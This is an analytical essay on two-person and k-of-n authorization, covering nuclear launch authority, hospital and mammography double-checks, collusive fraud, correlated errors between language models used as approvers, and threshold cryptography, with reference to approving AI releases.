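The Air Force had a reasonable case, even if it treated Hering badly. Officers in a bunker know almost nothing about why an order has come, so they are poorly placed to judge it. Individual refusals would also achieve little. If each officer independently had a 10% chance of refusing, both members of a crew would comply 81% of the time, and at least two of the five crews would vote to launch 99.4% of the time. Even if each officer had a 50% chance of refusing, the squadron would still launch 37% of the time.

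The armed forces measure how reliably crews comply. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes the military's definition, which is the probability that crews will receive a valid order and take every action needed to commit the weapon. A refusal on grounds of conscience would lower that probability, just as a broken radio would.

The detection of an incoming attack is better protected against common-cause failure. The United States compares data from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile launch, with data from ground radars, which track the missile in flight. Because the two rely on different physical principles, a fault that affects one is less likely to affect the other. But Knight-Boyle estimates that radar would detect a long-range missile roughly ten minutes after launch at the earliest, and the president would probably have less than ten minutes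 to decide. He might therefore order a launch on satellite data alone.

### The president's sole authority

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's consent. Knight-Boyle traces the written policy to a 1948 National Security Council paper, which left the decision to the president, and the Pentagon restated the policy in 2024. The policy was itself a safeguard, since civilians worried that generals might use the bomb on their own authority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes sole authority as one of several measures against rogue commanders and mistakes by crews. Blair remarked in *Princeton Alumni Weekly*'s *Q&A* that Cold War planners assumed the leader at the top would be sane.

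Insiders disagree about whether the people around a president could stop him. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected order would ask what was happening, bring in senior advisers and refuse if the order was illegal. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, also considers a launch out of the blue very unlikely. He sees much less protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war, when a strike is easier to justify legally and there is less time for questions.

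Blair was more pessimistic. He pointed out that the war room sends a launch order directly to the crews at the same time as to senior commanders, so a general's attempt to cancel it would almost certainly come too late. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) thought an unprovoked strike could succeed, especially if the president picked an existing plan against an acknowledged adversary. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Kehler describes what officers might do before the order goes out and Blair describes what they could do afterwards. In both, the only real check is a handful of people at a command centre, who would have to decide quickly whether to stall their commander-in-chief.

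Officials have twice tried to add an informal second approver. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told military officers to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if President Nixon ordered a launch. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers in the command system to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to block an order. According to the Congressional Research Service, military leaders may advise the president but must then transmit and implement his decision.

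### Proposals for a second approver

Betts and Waxman made the best-known proposal for a formal check in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017) and returned to the subject in *The President and the Bomb* (2018). The secretary of defense would certify that an order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. The requirement would not apply while the country was under enemy attack. Blair liked the first certification because it would also help against hackers who forged a presidential command. He warned that the second could become a rubber stamp unless lawyers settled firm guidelines in advance.

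For a first strike, the proposal would replace the president's sole authority with a 3-of-3 rule. But the president appoints the other two keyholders and can dismiss them, so a president determined to launch could look for a more compliant deputy. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter suggested in 2018 that the vice president and the Speaker of the House should have to agree instead. They would be considerably more independent, because the president can't dismiss either of them and the Speaker often belongs to the other party.

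Other proposals involve the whole of Congress. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025, would forbid the government to spend money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The bill, as quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, defines first use as any nuclear attack made before the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies. Sirota reads this as a way to give officers legal grounds for refusing an order. A milder bill, which Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025, would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal.

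Such bills have a poor record. After a Senate hearing on launch authority in November 2017, the committee's Republican chairman, Bob Corker, said he did not see a legislative solution, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The issue returned in autumn 2026, when more than 200 organizations urged Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*).

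### Speed and deterrence

The main argument against requiring a second approver is that it would weaken deterrence. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, starts from the always/never dilemma: nuclear weapons must always work when the president needs them and never work by accident or without authority. These requirements correspond to avoiding wrongful blocks and wrongful authorizations, respectively. Whitlark argues that if Congress could hold up an order, adversaries would doubt that the weapons would always work, and some might attack or try blackmail. Allies who rely on American protection might consider building their own nuclear weapons. She thinks even requiring two officials to certify an order would add complications and delay.

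The objection about delay is strongest when missiles are already on their way, but most reformers don't propose changing the rules for that case. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law-journal survey, finds that the proposals generally distinguish first use from a response to an attack. An hour's delay usually matters much less when the United States is choosing whether to strike first.

Even then, someone must decide whether an attack has begun or is about to begin, and Knight-Boyle expects that question to cause disputes and confusion in the chain of command. If a North Korean strike seemed imminent and irrevocable, to use Blair's example, approval from Congress might take too long. Another difficulty is that the American promise to defend allies includes the possibility of using nuclear weapons first. Requiring approval from two officials who could be reached by telephone would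 weaken that promise less than requiring a vote by 535 legislators, but it would also be a weaker check.

Duke University's *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) notes that the existing system has helped deter the use of nuclear weapons for more than seventy years. That is some evidence in the system's favor, but no president in that time is known to have ordered an unjustified strike and met resistance, so the record is little guide to how the system would handle such an order.

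### Russia and the United Kingdom

Outsiders know less about Russia's arrangements. Its published doctrine leaves the decision to the president. Most accounts agree that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a Cheget, a briefcase that connects its holder to the command system. Accounts differ on whether the president's order is enough or whether one of the other two must confirm it. Even if confirmation is required, it would offer limited independence, because the president appoints both men.

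In Britain, only the prime minister can authorize a nuclear strike. Officers aboard a Trident submarine authenticate the order together. British submarines have no equivalent of the American coded lock, so a crew acting together could physically launch without a code from shore. The Royal Navy resisted such locks in the 1960s on the ground that its officers could be trusted. Another argument against the locks is that a surprise attack on London might kill everyone able to send a code. Each prime minister writes letters of last resort, sealed instructions that the submarines carry in case the government has been destroyed. Britain accepts a somewhat greater risk that a crew will launch without authorization in exchange for a smaller risk that a legitimate launch will be blocked.

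### The submarine B-59

The most famous refusal by a nuclear keyholder supposedly took place on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers had trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and were dropping small explosive charges to signal that it should surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had no contact with Moscow, the batteries were nearly flat, and the heat was extreme. In the popular version, firing the torpedo required three officers to agree. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, wanted to fire, but Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, refused.

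The evidence for this is thin. It comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board and whose recollections appeared in a Russian book in 2002, forty years later. Orlov remembered Savitsky losing his temper and ordering the torpedo made ready, then calming down after talking with Arkhipov and Maslennikov. He described a conversation, not a vote, and did not present Maslennikov as eager to fire. Other veterans of the submarine force doubted that Savitsky gave the order at all.

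In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov placed the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, fired their guns nearby and blinded the officers on the bridge with searchlights. A captain could easily have concluded that he was under attack. Historians have good evidence that the torpedo was on board and that the submarine's officers were under severe strain, and Arkhipov probably helped to keep them calm. It is much less certain that he cast a deciding vote, or that any rule gave him one.

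Even in the modest version of the story, Arkhipov could restrain Savitsky partly because he was not Savitsky's subordinate, whereas most second keyholders on a ship are junior to the first. In other respects the officers' judgments were far from independent, since they all heard the same explosions, breathed the same foul air and lacked news from Moscow.

### Minot and Malmstrom

The two-person rule covers the handling of nuclear weapons as well as their launch, and one well-documented failure occurred in handling. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale in Louisiana, where the missiles were to be retired. All twelve should have had dummy warheads, but six had real ones. The aircraft stood at Minot overnight, flew to Louisiana the next day and stood there for hours before anyone noticed. For about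 36 hours, the Air Force did not know that six nuclear warheads were missing from storage.

The groups that took the missiles out of storage, moved them and loaded them should each have inspected them and caught the mistake. The bomber's radar navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which happened to be the harmless ones. If four independent checks each missed one error in a hundred, all four would miss the same error only once in 100 million cases. At Minot the checks failed together because each group relied on the one before it. Staff had also replaced the formal schedule with informal habits, so everyone was working from the same wrong idea of what was in the missiles.

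In January 2014, the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, who held the launch keys, had cheated on monthly proficiency exams, with some texting the answers to others. Investigators had found the messages while looking into illegal drug use. They eventually implicated about 100 of the base's roughly 200 launch officers. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders considered the scores when deciding promotions, and many officers believed they needed 100%.

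The Air Force said that the cheating had not endangered the weapons, and it had other evidence of competence because instructors also watch crews perform in simulators. But the exam no longer measured each officer's knowledge separately. Crew members who copy the same answers will share the same gaps in knowledge. They were also under the same pressure, which led them to cheat, and the vetting programme, which examines people one at a time, did not detect that pressure.

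### Sagan's argument about redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that adding safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) applied this argument to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He described three ways more guards could reduce security.

One is common-mode error, in which the added part creates a new way for the whole system to fail. For example, a guard hired to keep thieves out might let them in. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of employing such a person, and a site with 50 guards has almost 5%. Sagan's earlier research describes a nuclear example. In the 1960s, the Air Force kept a B-52 with nuclear bombs flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if contact with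 the base was lost, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the crash might have looked like a Soviet attack, the kind of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent.

Another problem is social shirking, in which people take less care when they believe others are checking too. Minot closely fits this description. The last problem is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take greater risks. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan warned that broadly helping new nuclear states make their weapons safer could backfire if it made those states overconfident in handling them. He favoured sharing only technology that improved safety without making the weapons readier for use. Arms Control Wonk (2009) raised a related worry that Pakistan could create new dangers by keeping a second set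 of weapons outside the usual depots.

Modelling offers some support for this. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simplified security force as it added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guards shirk or change sides.

Critics have answered in several ways. Kenneth Waltz, who debated Sagan for years over the spread of nuclear weapons, thought governments would take great care of weapons whose misuse could destroy them, and he pointed out that no accident had led to nuclear war. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, found organizations in which overlapping checks worked very well. People there looked for one another's mistakes and could report their own without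 punishment. Malmstrom had a very different atmosphere, which suggests that both sides may be right about different workplaces. Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, responded to Sagan's article with *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), and asking how many guards a job needs is more useful than reaching a general verdict on redundancy.

In the example of the guards, any guard can open the gate alone, so each new guard is another person who could betray the site, whereas under a two-person rule a single traitor is not enough. Adding people still increases the risk if the number of required consents stays at two. If one person in 1,000 is a traitor, the chance that a group contains at least two is about 1 in 22,000 for 10 people and about 1 in 850 for 50. Shirking is harder to fix by raising the threshold, because requiring a third signature gives the first two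 signers another reason to assume that someone else has looked.

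## What a second checker adds

Sagan's worry about shirking is hard to test on nuclear weapons, because serious errors are too rare to study statistically. Hospitals are a better place to test it, because staff check medicines and X-ray images in pairs every day, mistakes are common, and researchers can often establish the right answer afterwards.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double-check, the second nurse reads the order and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals part of the answer, for example by naming the drug in the syringe.

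In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and its written policy explained each step. The nurses double-checked 94% of those doses, but only 36 of the checks, about 1%, were independent, and the rest were primed.

A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. There were 72 errors for every 100 double-checked doses and 71 for every 100 others. The count is high partly because it includes any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the researchers found no significant effect. Only 231 doses had gone without a full check, so the estimate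 was imprecise. A second check might have lowered the odds of an error by about a third or raised them by about a fifth. These checks took roughly 133 hours of nurses' time a day at the hospital.

Second checks did better when they were voluntary. Nurses could choose whether to request one for 1,577 lower-risk doses, and did so for 416. The doses they had checked had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Less experienced nurses asked more often, which suggests they wanted help when they were unsure. Almost all of these checks were primed too, so a primed check can still help.

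Other evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) searched for every quantitative study of the practice and found 13, of which it rated three as good. One of the three linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no significant difference, and one measured only how often nurses complied. The largest trial, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on wards for elderly patients. Double-checking cut the error rate from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000, but the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors.

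In the best experiment in the review, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient, and the researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Pairs who had to double-check caught the wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for the other pairs, and caught the wrong drug every time, compared with 54%. A second independent nurse would not fully explain the gain for the dose, since two nurses who each had a 9% chance of noticing the error would catch it 17% of the time. But the numbers were small, and the double-checking pairs gave insulin, which may make nurses more careful whatever the rule, while the others gave a sedative.

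Checking seems to be even harder in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes exercises in which 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses reached the double-check, but all of them reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error.

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) agreed with the review that good studies were scarce but still recommended using independent double-checks judiciously. The Sydney results fit that advice fairly well, since second checks seemed to help when nurses asked for them but showed no clear benefit when a rule required them for most doses.

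### Two radiologists and one mammogram

Breast screening gives a more encouraging result. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied a Dutch region where two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing each other's verdict. The programme recalled a woman for further tests if either radiologist saw something suspicious, so sending her home required both to agree. This is a 2-of-2 rule, in which a missed cancer is a wrongful authorization and a needless recall is a wrongful block.

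Across 99,013 mammograms, the first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found 82 more, an increase of 13%. The second readers also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer, or about 6.5 for each extra cancer. The first readers had recalled fewer than four such women for each cancer they found.

The same data give a rough measure of how independent the two readers were. Another 162 women developed cancer before their next screening, and six more cancers were found only because the staff who took the images had flagged them. The first readers had therefore missed 250 of 866 cancers, or 29%. The second readers, also experts and working separately, missed 168 of those 250, or 67%. Equally skilled readers who failed independently would have missed only about 29% of them. Some of these tumours were probably invisible or absent at the time of screening, which widens the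 gap between the two rates. But Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts a gap when some cases are much harder than others, and this one is close to what nuclear engineers call high dependence.

When two readers at an English breast screening centre disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a further reading decides it. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of records on 805,206 women. According to Diagnostic Imaging, second readers accounted for 627 of the 7,055 cancers detected. The first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women, and recalling everyone flagged by either reader would have raised that to 6.19%. Arbitration reduced it to 4.08%. The centres therefore found more cancers and recalled fewer women than single readers would have, but this took more work.

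Smaller studies are less conclusive. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* covered 28,636 women. Double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the 8% gain is close to the English one, so the study was probably too small to confirm a gain of that size. The choice of second reader also matters. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, two of the eight radiologists specialized in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

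### Why radiologists do better than nurses

Seeing the first checker's answer influences the second checker, but the evidence is mixed on whether hiding it improves detection. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, which used data on 1,119,191 women in England, found that second readers were more likely to recall a woman if they could see that the first reader had done so. Such agreement also means that the case skips arbitration. Hiding the first verdict reduced the odds of recall by about 8% but had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. Earlier research cited in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that blinded readers recalled more women and detected more cancers.

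A second checker's access to the original evidence may matter more than whether they know the first checker's answer. A radiologist who knows the first verdict can still examine the whole image, while a nurse called over after a drug has been prepared may see only a syringe of clear liquid and be told what it contains. For an AI release, the equivalent would be giving the second approver the test results, and preferably the model itself, instead of the first approver's summary.

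The second checker also needs time. The Dutch radiologists each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year, and second readings were part of their scheduled work. In Sydney, the second nurse had to interrupt other work for an average of 6.4 minutes. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses skip checks, along with a belief that the risk is low.

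In the Dutch programme, a second radiologist could have a woman recalled without persuading anyone. But a second nurse who finds a mistake usually has to tell a colleague face to face, and Koyama and colleagues report that junior nurses sometimes fail to correct senior ones. An outside auditor can be in a similar position if paid by the company seeking approval.

A second checker's effect on responsibility is harder to measure. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites research suggesting that a second check diffuses responsibility, which resembles the shirking that Sagan described. The Dutch programme recorded each radiologist's verdict separately, and a supervising radiologist discussed all the recall decisions with staff every six weeks. These records make it possible to identify a reader who often misses cancers, but Coolen and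 colleagues could not rule out that first readers behave differently when they know someone else will look. If the first readers were less careful for that reason, a radiologist working alone might find more than 616 cancers, and the second reader's true contribution would be smaller than 82.

### When the second person is an accomplice

These nurses and radiologists were trying to get the right answer. Joint authorization must also stop people who deliberately try to misuse the AI, and it fails if the second keyholder joins them.

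The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys investigators about people who defraud the organizations they work for. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. One person acted alone in 51% of cases, with a median loss of $55,000. Two people acted together in 18%, with a median loss of $125,000, and three or more in 31%, with a median loss of $324,000.

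ACFE suggests that losses rise because people working together can get around controls more easily. That is plausible, but a larger fraud may also need more people to carry it out.

The survey includes only frauds that someone detected and investigated, so it probably misses many collusive ones. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, so a thief who recruits a colleague removes one person who might have reported the fraud. A second bias works in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which is stronger. ACFE asked each investigator to describe only the largest recent case, which overrepresents collusion because collusive frauds tend to be larger.

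The 49% is the share of detected frauds that involved accomplices, not the chance that a second keyholder will agree to help a thief. Good controls can raise that share. If a company required two signatures for every payment and nobody could evade the rule alone, every remaining payment fraud would involve either collusion or a deceived signer. More than half of the frauds in the survey occurred because controls were missing or someone overrode them, so many of the people who acted alone may never have needed a second signature.

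Keyholders from different organizations can also collude. Fellow employees made up 48% of the accomplices, but suppliers made up 29% and customers 11%. The median loss was $200,000 when employees colluded with each other, $240,000 when a supplier was involved and $372,000 when a customer was. An AI company's staff and its outside auditor might likewise share an interest in a quick approval, even though they work for different employers.

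### When the second checker is an AI model

The value of an AI model as a second approver depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first approver, which may also rely on a model. Developers and regulators will be tempted to use one because it can read every document in a request, doesn't get tired and costs little.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

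Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But buying the second model from another supplier would not eliminate shared errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Accurate models still make fewer errors in total, but the second one catches a smaller share of the first one's mistakes than its own accuracy would suggest.

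These percentages do not measure how often two approvers will fail together. When the only answers are yes and no, two approvers who are both wrong always agree, so an institution needs to know how often the second is wrong when the first is. A second model that repeats half of the first one's mistakes only halves the risk, as does a second officer under high dependence.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to an approver's work. They used one model's answers to grade the other models, as developers often do when no human has marked the questions. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given. It often overrated models from its own company especially. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked them down when they were right and it was wrong. An approver that judged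 requests against its own answers could likewise wrongly authorize some and wrongly block others.

Models have improved a lot since that study, but a recent benchmark still shows the pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. If 15 models failed independently, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, even if each model were right only 75% of the time. Colombian law is a narrow subject, and models may share fewer errors on other tasks.

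At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody can tell from the votes alone which models were right. An institution could still use disagreement as English screening centres do, by sending any request on which the models differ to another reviewer. This would catch many errors that a majority vote misses, but it would also delay many harmless requests and would miss the questions that every model gets wrong.

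A human reviewer might add more independence than another model. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' responses on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. That finding doesn't show whether people and models also fail on different requests for dangerous capabilities. A reviewer who read the model's verdict before the evidence would probably lose some independence, as the second readers in England did.

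## Splitting a secret key: threshold cryptography

A written rule about consent works only if people follow it, and the nurses in Sydney rarely did their double-checks independently, though their hospital required it. Threshold cryptography makes a k-of-n rule much harder to skip. It splits a secret key, a long number that lets a computer decrypt files or sign messages, among n holders so that at least k of them must act together to use it. Such a key might be needed to decrypt a file of model weights or to sign the order to release one, and an employee in a hurry could not do either alone.

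### Shamir's method

The method began with a puzzle about padlocks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can, and no two groups can share a lock. The cabinet needs 462 locks, one for each group of five, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) replaced the locks with a single number for each person.

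For a 2-of-3 rule, the method uses a straight line. Two points determine a line, but infinitely many lines pass through any single point. A dealer makes the secret the line's height at x = 0, picks the slope at random, and gives each holder the height at a different nonzero x. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime number, which means each result is replaced by its remainder after division by that prime.

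Suppose the prime is 11, the secret is 7 and the random slope is 3. The line is 7 + 3x, and the three holders receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3.

| Holder | 7 + 3x | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |

The first and third holders can recover the secret together. The line's height goes from 10 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 3, a change of −5, which equals 6 modulo 11. Dividing by the two steps gives a slope of 3. The secret is the height at x = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7.

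The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret, however powerful their computer. If the secret were 0, a slope of 10 would produce the share of 10. If it were 1, a slope of 9 would, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope. The dealer must allow a slope of zero, which makes every share equal to the secret, because excluding it would let the first holder rule out 10 as the secret.

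Real keys need a far larger prime. For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. Any k points determine the polynomial, but k − 1 points reveal nothing about the secret. Shamir especially liked rules with n = 2k − 1, such as 3-of-5. If a fire destroyed two of the five shares and a thief copied two of the remaining three, the owners could still recover the key, but the thief could not. If a rule requires every share, losing one makes the key unrecoverable. In 2025 an association of cryptographers used such a rule and could not count the votes in its election because one trustee had lost a share.

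### The dealer and the moment of reassembly

Plain secret sharing has two weak points. One is the dealer, who knows the whole secret before splitting it. Anyone who bribes the dealer or copies the dealer's computer gets the key, however high the threshold k is.

The other is the moment when the holders put their shares together. Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine accepts cards from any three executives, rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. He pointed out that the machine holds no secret between uses. But if someone had tampered with the machine, it could keep a copy of the key after signing one legitimate cheque, and that person could then sign cheques without the executives.

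Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each holder draws a random line and privately sends every other holder one point on it. Each holder then adds up the three numbers for their own position, including the one from their own line.

| Line | Number for holder 1 | Number for holder 2 | Number for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 draws 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Holder 2 draws 4 + 5x | 9 | 3 | 8 |
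| Holder 3 draws 1 + 8x | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Total, modulo 11 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The totals are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 7 + 3x. The secret is still 7, but nobody has calculated it. Practical versions add a proof that the numbers each holder hands out lie on one line, since a dishonest holder could otherwise hand out inconsistent shares.

Threshold signatures remove the reassembly. They work because the secret is a weighted sum of the shares. When the first and third holders take part, the weights are 7 and 5, and 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves 7 modulo 11. The weights depend only on who takes part, so they can be public. In a common type of signature named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, the signer computes

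z = r + c × s

where s is the secret key, r is a fresh random number and c is a number calculated from the message and other public values. Each holder i can work out one part of this alone, as zᵢ = rᵢ + c × wᵢ × sᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight and sᵢ the share. Suppose that c is 4 and the two holders pick 8 and 9 as their random numbers. The first holder's part comes to 2 and the third's to 10, which add up to 1 modulo 11. A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 8 + 9 would also have got 1. The holders have signed without either of them, or any machine, having the key.

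*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail FROST, the best-known scheme of this kind. In the first round, the holders exchange commitments to their random numbers, and in the second they return their parts of the signature. Each holder uses two random numbers and ties them to the message and to everyone's commitments, which blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes. A holder must never use the same random numbers for two different signatures, because an observer could then subtract one part from the other and solve for that holder's share of the key.

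A FROST signature looks like one from a single signer, so existing software can check it unchanged. But the signature does not reveal which holders took part, so an institution that wants to hold them to account must keep its own records. Connolly and colleagues also leave key generation outside the protocol and describe a trusted dealer in an appendix. An organization that uses FROST may therefore have had the whole key on one computer at some point.

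The same approach works for decryption, but it keeps only the key divided. The decrypted file ends up whole on somebody's machine. Running an AI model while its weights remain split is a much harder problem.

### Refreshing the shares

A thief who steals one share this year may steal another in five years. To prevent the thief from combining them, Shamir proposed drawing a new line through the same secret. If the dealer replaces 7 + 3x with 7 + 8x, the shares become 4, 1 and 9, while the secret remains 7. A thief who copied the first holder's old share, 10, and later obtains the third holder's new share, 9, will calculate the wrong secret, 5.

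Later schemes refresh shares without a dealer. Each holder draws a random line that starts from zero and sends out points on it, and everyone adds the points to their existing shares. Regular refreshing protects about as well as regularly replacing the key, and it is less disruptive because the key stays the same and nobody outside the group has to do anything. But the holders must erase their old shares, including any in backups, and refreshing does not help if a thief gets k shares between two refreshes.

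### What the proofs cover

Shamir proved that anyone with fewer than k shares learns nothing about the secret from them, however much computing power they have. Proofs for threshold signatures are weaker. They show that an attacker who controls fewer than k holders cannot produce a valid signature without help from honest ones, if a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve and a standard scrambling function behaves as if its output were random. The proofs also depend on the software following its specification.

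Security proofs for threshold schemes assume that the attacker has corrupted fewer than k holders. The mathematics enforces the k-of-n rule exactly, but it does not lower each holder's chance of failing or the beta factor.

Proofs also differ in the attacker they consider. A passive attacker reads what corrupted holders know, while an active one also makes them send false messages. An adaptive attacker chooses whom to corrupt as the protocol unfolds. A real thief would probably be adaptive, and security against adaptive attackers is the hardest to prove. Brandao (2025), in *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*, explained that schemes submitted to the American standards institute NIST need a proof of security against active attackers, but only a technical argument for security against adaptive ones. This gap matters less for small groups. A 5-of-9 scheme has only 126 possible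 sets of four corrupted holders, so a proof that works for any set fixed in advance also covers an adaptive attacker, though with a guarantee 126 times weaker. With a few hundred holders, there are too many possible sets for this argument to work.

### NIST's call for threshold schemes

Organizations that want to buy such a system have had little official guidance. FROST's specification is an informational document, not a standard. NIST began exploring the field some years ago and issued a formal call in January 2026. The *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks teams to submit specifications, open-source code and measurements for signing, decryption, key generation and several more advanced techniques. Experts will then review the submissions in public. The aim is to build reference material that can inform later recommendations, so a successful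 submission will not automatically become a standard.

The call is still at an early stage. A team must present a preview before it can submit a full package, and NIST lists 60 previews from three rounds, the last of which ended in October. In late November, NIST had not confirmed deadlines for the packages. At least three previews describe ways to split the key for ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Such computers could eventually break the signatures that FROST produces. A government that wanted to put AI controls under a threshold key in 2027 would therefore have plenty of published designs to choose from, but no NIST standard.

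### The internet's root key

The longest-running public example of a split key protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Signatures let a computer check that an answer is genuine, and the chain of signatures leads to one root key. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its IANA department. Four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet in a secure room to use the key, in what they call a key ceremony.

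Two facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, hold copies of the key inside tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules. Each facility has seven crypto officers, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate a module. Seven other people hold shares of another key that protects the backups, and five of them would have to take part in a recovery. None of the holders may be affiliated with ICANN, the ICANN subsidiary that runs the ceremony, or Verisign, which manages the next key down. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists all 21 holders, who come from 17 countries, including Tanzania, Chile, Sri Lanka and China.

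This arrangement is closer to Shamir's cheque-signing machine than to FROST, because each module holds the whole root key and the officers' smart cards only switch the module on. Each card stays at the facility in a safe deposit box that opens with two keys, one held by the officer and one by an administrator, as a participant explained on a mailing list in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*. Because the policy publishes the PIN for every card (11223344), the officers' protection against misuse comes from their metal keys and their presence in the room.

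On 11 February 2020, the day before a scheduled ceremony in El Segundo, staff found during routine maintenance that one of the safes would not open. Davies (2020) announced a postponement in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*. According to The Register (2020), a locksmith then spent two working days drilling out the lock. The safe was open on 15 February, and Davies (2020) set the ceremony for the next midnight UTC, about three days late, in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*.

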